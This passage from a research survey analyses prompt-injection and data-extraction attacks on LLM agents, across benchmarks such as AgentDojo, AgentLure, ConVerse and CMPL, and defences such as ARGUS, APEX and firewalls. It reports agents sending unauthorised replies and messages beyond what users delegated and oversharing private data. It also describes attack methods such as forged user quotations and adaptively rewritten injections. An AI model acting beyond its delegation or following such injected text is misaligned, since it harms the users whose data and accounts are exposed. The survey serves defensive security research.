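Attack success also depends on the task, whatever the attacker knows. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request leaves open. Some requests give every detail, some name the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, and some leave even the action open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the action was open, against 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with 83.3% against 54.6% and 36.2%.

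The attacker's text in this test did not depend on the request, so the gap comes from the tasks. Judging by its percentages, the open group had only 24 cases, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. The difference also makes AgentLure's 28.8% more puzzling, since all of its tasks leave something open and so should be easier to attack than AgentDojo's mixture. This suggests that the low rate is due to the goals or the wording.

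There is better evidence that a fitting injection weakens defences, though it comes from comparing separate studies. *APEX* (2026), which presents a later defence, tests three of the same methods against AgentDojo's generic attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. For delimiters, it uses Spotlighting, a family of techniques for marking outside text.

| Defence | ASR, generic attacks on AgentDojo | ASR, context-aware attacks on AgentLure |
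|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 28.8% |
| Delimiters or similar marking | 0.2% | 34.7% |
| Tool filter | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| MELON | 0.6% | 1.6% |

Marking outside text stopped 99% of the otherwise successful generic attacks but none of the context-aware ones. The tool filter stopped 99% of the generic attacks and 70% of the context-aware ones, while MELON stopped about the same share of both. Weng and colleagues ran ARGUS on both benchmarks themselves, and it stopped 87% of the otherwise successful attacks on each.

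This difference may not be due to tailoring, because the models also differ and the same marking can fail against generic attacks. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the attacker supplies their own tools, *APEX* reports that Spotlighting reduced the ASR only from 59.8% to 51.1%. Weng and colleagues class that benchmark's attacks as generic, so a defence's results can vary this widely between benchmarks without any tailoring.

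Ma and colleagues describe a mechanism that doesn't require knowing the user's request either. Their attacker revised the injected text over six rounds, seeing only how often it worked. Against PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every standard attack, the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0% to 28.0%. It was 54.2% for tasks that left the action open and 17.3% for fully specified ones. When the user has told the agent to do whatever a page lists, the attacker can add another item to the list, which a filter that looks for commands treats as data.

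The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (an information-tracking method) restrict the agent's actions, and each kept the ASR at or below 11% in every group of tasks. For open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT often allow only read-only tools, which is safe but may not be what the user wanted. DRIFT lowered utility by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini.

Contextual knowledge probably helps an attack get past a defence more than it helps make an undefended agent obey, at least when the defence works by recognising text that looks out of place. The clearest evidence is the four-way test of ContextLure, in which adding a fact from the user's conversation to a plain message helped more against some defences than with no defence. The attacker's choice of goal may contribute as much as the wording to the large differences on AgentLure. A second payment gets past the tool filter however the attacker phrases it,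 because it needs the same tool as the first.

### What the user delegated

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that inspecting the text cannot settle whether an action is proper. They apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to agents' actions. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context, which depend on the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the kind of information and the conditions under which it may pass. For an agent's actions, what the user has delegated largely determines those conditions. An automatic reply to a supplier is proper if the user asked the assistant to handle confirmations, but not if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox.

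To test this, they had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one email, the clause claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, for example under a company policy. In the other, it says only that an automatic reply would be fine.

They then tested whether two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart from the email alone. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with the false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. The older Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it tended to give neutral emails slightly higher scores.

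The detectors had little chance of catching the attacks because the rules for writing the emails forbade the kind of phrase that such detectors learn to spot, and required words such as "assistant" in both versions. A detector trained on these pairs could no doubt learn to recognise claims of prior approval, but it would then also flag true claims, since companies do have policies and managers do approve things. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that Prompt Guard 2 is bad at detecting the attacks it is designed for, but they are good evidence that those attacks don't include this kind.

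The researchers also gave the emails to two open-weight models acting as assistants, and varied the user's request. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| Model | Read only, neutral email | Read only, false claim | May reply, neutral email | May reply, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

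The correct rates are 0% in the first two columns and about 100% in the last two. The false claim raised the rate by only 3 to 4 points when the user had asked the model only to read. The models mainly failed by replying without permission, whether or not anyone had lied to them. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, did much worse than the original. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have covered only typical injection patterns, or that its assumptions conflicted with a system prompt that allowed some replies.

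Emails that the attacker could revise succeeded far more often than the fixed claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the attacker, knew the assistant's system prompt and wrote up to 45 emails for each of 150 cases. The assistant, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4%, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The emails written against Claude also worked unchanged on other commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro sent the unauthorised reply in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

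The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. In a recorded example, Claude recognised that a plain claim of permission came from the sender, but mistook the forged quotation for the user's own words. The attacker needs context to write the forgery, because it has to name the right person and give permission for the reply the attacker wants.

One answer to the classifier test is to let the detector see more. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out that most earlier detectors judge the outside text without the user's request. Theirs reads both. For each sentence s_j in a document s, it compares the numerical representation φ of the request q and the document with and without that sentence:

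x_j = φ([q; s]) − φ([q; s without s_j]).

A sentence that belongs there should change the representation differently from one that doesn't, and a classifier learns the difference. The researchers report that their detector outperformed earlier ones in utility, security or both on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, including against reworded attacks. It could in principle use the difference between a request to summarise and a request to reply, which Prompt Guard never receives. But it is no better able than Prompt Guard to check whether a manager really approved something.

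### How far "always" follows

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian back their title with a short proof. Suppose that an agent can find itself in two situations that look identical to it. In one, a genuine bill gives the electricity company's new account. In the other, an attacker has forged a bill that gives the attacker's account, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. Since the agent has the same information in both, it pays with the same probability p. The chance of paying the forger is p and the chance of refusing the genuine bill is 1 − p, so

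p + (1 − p) = 1.

When forged and genuine bills look the same to an agent, it pays both at the same rate. If it pays only 10% of the forged bills, it must also refuse 90% of the genuine ones. Whatever rule it follows, either its chance of paying a forged bill or its chance of refusing a genuine one is at least 50%.

The proof is sound, but it covers one pair of situations and doesn't establish how common such pairs are. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the theorem does not show that a pair exists in every deployment, and that additional verification can make the two situations distinguishable. If the agent can look up the company's registered account or ask the user about a changed payee, the two bills no longer look the same. A forged quotation from the user is even easier to check in principle, because the software could search the user's sent mail for the original. "Always" therefore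 follows only for an agent that must decide alone on claims that it can't check. The paper predicts that this situation will become more common as agents become more autonomous.

Part of the ambiguity comes from the user rather than the attacker, and clearer delegation reduces it. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task the user had authorised and also to message an outsider, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, though there was no attacker. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Past requests also helped the agents judge new ones. After handling some legitimate requests from the same person, Claude carried out 7.0% of the requests that exceeded its permission, down from 29.9%, and GPT-5.4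 carried out 24.5%, down from 36.2%.

ARGUS is a practical reply to the argument because it lets the agent act on a document while stopping most of the attacks hidden in it. Most of AgentLure's injections evidently do not create a perfect pair. For example, the demand for a service charge refers to a policy that appears nowhere else, and the rest of the bill is enough to work out the right payment. An attacker who adds a false claim to a true document has to make it agree with everything else the agent has seen, and the people rewriting the attacks seldom managed this even with full knowledge of ARGUS.

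A forged invoice did get past ARGUS. The attacker's account was the only one the agent could find, and every detail of the payment led back to the invoice, so ARGUS allowed the payment. Weng and colleagues describe this as a problem of document authenticity, which signed records or a check of the issuer would have to solve. It is also exactly the pair of situations that the proof describes. ARGUS makes such pairs rarer but can't remove them. It also makes some of the predicted errors in the other direction, having blocked at least one action in 7.5% of runs without an attack.

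*APEX* takes a stricter approach, turning the user's request into a fixed contract before the agent reads anything. The contract states which actions are allowed and where their details may come from. Attacks never succeeded on AgentDojo or on four of the five other benchmarks in the paper, and succeeded 0.56% of the time on the fifth. AgentLure was not among these benchmarks. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover harm that the contract permits, as when the user authorises a reply based on an email thread and the attacker has written part of the thread. A request to carry out the to-do items in an email can't be fully written into a contract in advance. For such tasks, the paper proposes limiting who may give instructions and requiring the user's approval whenever those limits change.

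## Conversations in which another party asks for private data

An outside agent, such as one run by a travel company or an insurer, can explain to the user's assistant why it is requesting a detail and ask again if the first answer is incomplete, whereas an attacker who hides text in a bill has to write it in advance. Gomaa and colleagues released ConVerse, a benchmark for such conversations, in November 2025 and published a fuller version in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The assistants often gave away what the outside agent asked for. It is harder to tell how much the attacker's knowledge of the user contributed, because every attacker in the benchmark has that knowledge.

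### Planning a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package

ConVerse covers travel, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each domain. The assistant can search the user's emails, bank transactions, medical records and calendar, and use tools such as email. The user gives it an open-ended task, such as planning a house purchase in Toronto within a budget. The outside agent has a catalogue of 158 to 184 options per domain, and the two agents negotiate until the assistant produces a finished plan.

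The outside agent helps with the plan while carrying out the attack. It has an item of data to obtain, a plausible reason for needing it, and instructions to give up after a few turns if the assistant resists. In one conversation, it recommended places in Greece for climbing and diving, then asked for the user's medical insurance number, saying this was standard for risky activities. In the five privacy attacks that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the requests came in the second or third turn, after the assistant had chosen a destination or received a price, and the assistant never asked for proof that the data was required.

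The 611 privacy attacks seek three kinds of data:

- Unrelated data has no bearing on the task, such as the user's employer when the task is a holiday.
- Related but private data touches on the task, but the outside agent doesn't need it. The dates of past trips are an example.
- Related and useful data helps with the plan in a general form. An estate agent may need to know that the user wants a guest room, but not that a partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver.

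GPT-5 compares the conversation with the exact passages the attack targeted and judges whether the data leaked. Reworded and partial disclosures count as leaks. For related and useful data, GPT-5 instead judges whether the assistant gave the raw detail when the general form would have been enough.

The judge seems reliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejudged six models' conversations, the rates changed by less than 5 percentage points for every model except GPT-5, whose rate fell from 88.51% to 81.64%. One of the researchers also checked 80 privacy judgements and found no errors.

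### Leakage and unauthorised actions by model

Another 253 attacks concern security. In these, the attacker tries to make the assistant buy unwanted extras, cancel existing plans or send harmful emails. All seven models are commercial, and only four were tested in all three domains.

| Model | Privacy ASR, travel | Privacy ASR, all domains | Security ASR, travel | Security ASR, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
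| GPT-5 | 88.51% | 84.68% | 55.32% | 60.39% |
| Grok 3 | 67.97% | | 42.86% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% | | 32.58% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77% | 72.89% | 4.35% | 10.66% |
| o3-mini | 53.39% | 60.37% | 17.71% | 36.82% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.52% | | 2.15% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% | 37.91% | 18.95% | 23.87% |

The paper's headline ranges for attack success are 37% to 88% for privacy and 2% to 60% for security. Each range combines one endpoint from the travel results with one from the results for all domains. In travel alone, privacy attacks succeeded in 28% to 89% of cases and security attacks in 2% to 55%.

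Claude Sonnet 4 rarely took an unauthorised action but disclosed data in nearly three quarters of the privacy attacks, so caution about actions evidently doesn't extend to disclosures. Asking models to consider first whether a disclosure or action was necessary helped somewhat, lowering the success rate of privacy attacks in the travel domain from 67.16% to 43.54% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.56% to 16.74% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

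### Data close to the task

Gomaa and colleagues break down leakage by how it relates to the task for one model (Claude Sonnet 4) in two domains. The table gives the ASR with 95% margins of error.

| Data requested | Insurance | Real estate |
|---|---|---|
| Related and useful | 94.12% ± 5.25 | 90.91% ± 7.82 |
| Related but private | 83.18% ± 7.06 | 77.78% ± 15.07 |
| Unrelated | 57.69% ± 17.75 | 71.67% ± 11.13 |

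Related and useful data leaked most, partly because the assistant has to share some version of it, and a leak means only that it shared too much detail. Comparing related but private data with unrelated data is fairer because the judge used the same test for both. Their leak rates differ by 25 points in insurance and 6 in real estate.

The percentages and margins match whole-number counts, such as 15 leaks in 26 attempts for unrelated data in insurance. Based on these counts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap in insurance but could easily explain the one in real estate. Across both domains, related but private data leaked in 110 of 134 attempts (82%) and unrelated data in 58 of 86 (67%). The uncertainty is larger than the margins indicate because all these attempts involve only eight users. There is no breakdown for travel, where this model leaked least.

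The results by type of data support the same conclusion. In insurance, health data leaked in 96% of attacks and financial data in 66%. In real estate, health data leaked in 50% and financial data in 88%. Each type leaked more where the task gave the outside agent a reason to ask about it. If health data were simply easier to obtain, it would have leaked more than financial data in both domains. However, the 50% figure is based on only eight cases, four of which leaked.

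A request for private data is harder to refuse when it fits the task, because the assistant can't avoid the subject entirely. A model can refuse to share passwords with anyone, as several models did in the banking tests, but it can't plan a house purchase without discussing money, so it has to decide each time how much detail to give. In one conversation, the outside agent asked about recent purchases of outdoor equipment, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant only needed to confirm that the user owned climbing and diving gear, but it also gave the dates, prices and shop.

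In all five privacy conversations, the assistant looked up the requested information and passed on what it found, without considering whether the level of detail was appropriate. But if a diving centre really does require a doctor's name, an assistant that refuses to give it can't finish the booking, and it is instructed to press on with the task. The assistant had no trusted source to check the claim against. Gomaa and colleagues suggest giving assistants such a source, but did not test this.

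### Whether better assistants leak more

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that models which personalise plans better are also more vulnerable to these attacks. They measure plan quality by rating (which reflects how well the chosen options suit the user) and coverage (the share of required parts the assistant completed).

Across the seven models in the travel tests, leakage correlates with rating at 0.56 and with coverage at 0.72. With so few models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.75. Some pairs of models also contradict the claim. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same rating (8.07 and 8.12), but GPT-5's leakage rate was 33 percentage points higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower rating than Claude Haiku 3.5 and leaked twice as often.

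The link with coverage may be stronger because Claude Haiku 3.5 left about a third of its plans unfinished, and an assistant that does less of the work probably has fewer chances to disclose anything.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, provides better evidence that good personalisation does not require leakage. It reports results across all three domains for three of the models, with and without a firewall (a layer of protection between the assistant and the outside agent).

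| Model | ASR, without and with firewall | Rating, without and with | Coverage, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.89%, 16.77% | 8.33, 8.55 | 96.28%, 99.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.91%, 10.18% | 7.23, 7.78 | 82.81%, 92.93% |
| GPT-5 | 84.68%, 10.20% | 7.99, 8.35 | 96.55%, 91.49% |

With the firewall, leakage fell by 28 to 74 points and the plans suited the users slightly better. Only GPT-5 lost some coverage. Much of what the assistants disclosed was therefore unnecessary for a good plan.

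*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the claim some support. The study tested pairs of agents running open-weight models on cooperative tasks, such as a conversation with a landlord or a psychiatrist, with no attacker. Models that shared more of the information the task required generally also shared more that they should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B shared about 26% of the necessary facts and 0.9% of the inappropriate ones, while the thinking version of Qwen3-4B shared 41% and 4.0%.

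The pattern doesn't hold for model size, since the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B shared less of both than the 4B model. Sharma and colleagues call the link structural, but their prompt test suggests developers can weaken it. Telling both agents to respect the context in which someone had shared information reduced average leakage, while the share of necessary facts disclosed stayed at about 33%.

### An adversary that adapts its questions

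In ConVerse, the attacker starts with a particular request and reason. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested an adversary that decides what to ask as the conversation goes on. In its method, CMPL, the adversary questions an agent that is explicitly instructed to keep certain facts private, even if that makes it less helpful.

In one scenario, the agent represents a hospital and answers an insurance agent's questions about a claim. It may discuss the patient's current conditions and latest visit, but not their family medical history or mental health. In the other, the agent arranges a job interview and may reveal only the free slots in a calendar. The adversary tries to learn about confidential meetings or other job interviews. Each test covers 20 invented people and allows up to 100 turns. The agent runs on the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B, as does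 the adversary in the main tests.

After each answer, the adversary reviews the conversation and chooses its next question. One version follows a plan with several intermediate goals, and the other, called reactive, chooses only its next move. Das and colleagues compared both versions with two earlier attacks. The first made 100 attempts per person, using single messages that don't build on one another. The second, adapted from the firewall paper, holds a conversation.

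| Data sought | Single messages | Earlier conversational attack | Planned | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

For confidential meetings, both earlier attacks again failed every time. The main results give 35% for the planned version and 45% for the reactive one, but other parts of the paper give different counts, including the same two figures swapped.

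The new attacks do much better than single messages, but the comparison somewhat favours them. Das and colleagues chose the agent's safety instructions because they worked well against single-message attacks. For family medical history, the advantage over the earlier conversational attack is only two to four people out of 20, which could be chance. The calendar results are more convincing because the adaptive versions obtained data about at least several of the 20 people, while the earlier attacks obtained none.

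The adversary succeeded more often with a stronger model, even though the agent stayed the same. When the planned version sought family medical history, it succeeded for 11 of the 20 people (55%) with an 8-billion-parameter model, 13 (65%) with a 32-billion-parameter model and 18 (90%) with a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper says the risk nearly doubled from the smallest model to the largest, but it rose by a factor of 1.6. The middle model also comes from a different developer, so the models differed in more than size.

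With an ordinary conversation partner, the agents usually finished their task in two to five turns and leaked nothing. The adversary delayed the task to gain time. With the planned version of the adversary, the chance of a leak per turn usually peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges and then declined. Limiting the length of conversations would therefore probably prevent some leaks, although the reactive version was most dangerous near the start.

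### What the attacker learns along the way

CMPL's adversary is given the scenario and the kind of fact to extract, but has no access to the person's records. In a published example, it also starts with a patient's name, insurer and policy number. Anything else it uses must come from the conversation.

Das and colleagues define the adversary's aim in a way that separates this new knowledge from what it had at the start. For each possible value v of the private fact, the gain by turn t is

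gain = Pr(v given the conversation up to turn t) − Pr(v at the start).

The adversary tries to make this gain reach a set threshold as early as possible. If its estimate of the chance that a patient has depression rises from 10% to 90%, it has gained 80 percentage points. An adversary that had already seen the patient's prescriptions might start at 90% and gain almost nothing from the same conversation.

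The adversary can infer a private fact that the agent never states. One agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression. In the mental health tests, the planned version identified the condition for 70% of the people and the reactive version for 60%. But the planned version also assigned a condition to every patient who had none, because it overinterpreted general discussion of anxiety or depression. An attacker without the records can't distinguish these errors from correct inferences.

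Later turns can help an attacker either because it learns something or because the agent becomes more cooperative. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li rule out the second explanation by testing agents that remember nothing between rounds, while the attacker sees all earlier replies. The attack success rate was 0% to 1% when they counted only the first message, so almost all of the attacker's success must come from what it learns or from having more attempts.

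Follow-up questions reveal more private information even when the person asking is not an attacker. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write replies for a user who wanted to keep some facts private. A simulated recipient asked two natural follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the private facts from the exchange. The follow-ups raised the share of exact guesses by an average of 6.2 percentage points when the assistant had no privacy strategy, and by 11.8 points when its strategy was to answer in general terms.

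A vague answer narrows down the possibilities and shows that the sender is holding something back, which invites another question. This is a problem for ConVerse's standard, which treats a general answer as the right one for related and useful data. General answers still gave some protection in Xiao and colleagues' results, where the guesser's score averaged about 0.24 with general answers and 0.29 without a strategy, on a scale where 1 means it got every fact exactly right. Leaving the fact out protected it better, with an average of about 0.16. Both strategies made the replies less useful than having no strategy, by about the same amount.

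When nobody is attacking, more turns don't always increase leakage. When Sharma and colleagues lengthened their cooperative conversations from one turn to six, leakage rose from 1.6% to 4.9% for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. It stayed the same for the thinking version of Qwen3-8B and rose only slightly, from a very low level, for Llama 3.1 8B.

### The missing control group

ConVerse has no untargeted attacks. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate requests based on each user's profile, then refined and checked them. Some requests reveal knowledge of that profile. For example, one asks for details of a climbing trip on a particular date, which a travel company would not normally know about. Other requests ask about relatives or a doctor, which nearly every traveller has. A service provider could write those knowing only the task, which the assistant has to tell it anyway.

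The unrelated requests can't serve as the untargeted group because the attacker still knows that the requested data exists and gives reasons that fit the task, such as safety clearance for a dive. This may be why these requests worked about two thirds of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.

To measure how much the profile helps the attacker, the researchers would have to run the same conversations with an outside agent that had never seen it. To measure how much a fitting reason helps, they would have to keep the request and replace the reason with a generic one. Without these tests, we can't tell how much GPT-5's 88.51% would have changed against an attacker who knew less. CMPL doesn't resolve this because its adversary always knows the scenario, and its agent runs on a different model with stricter instructions.

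The results support a narrower conclusion, that an attacker who knows the task and will accept any private fact does better by asking for one close to the task. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was about 15 points over the two domains. It comes from choosing what to ask for, which requires knowing the task but not the person.

Knowing the person matters most when few people have the data in question. ConVerse's ASR applies only to users who have the requested item, so for an attacker who asks everyone,

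share of users who leak it = share of users who have it × ASR.

Suppose that assistants give in to 80% of requests for private data, that 95% of users have a regular doctor, and that 5% have an appointment at a fertility clinic. An attacker who hasn't read the users' profiles and asks every assistant for the doctor's name gets it for 76% of users, close to the 80% success rate of an attacker who has read them. If the first attacker asks about fertility appointments instead, only 4% of users have one leaked. The attacker who has read the profiles can ask only about users who have an appointment, and so still succeeds 80% of the time without alerting the other 95% with a strange question.
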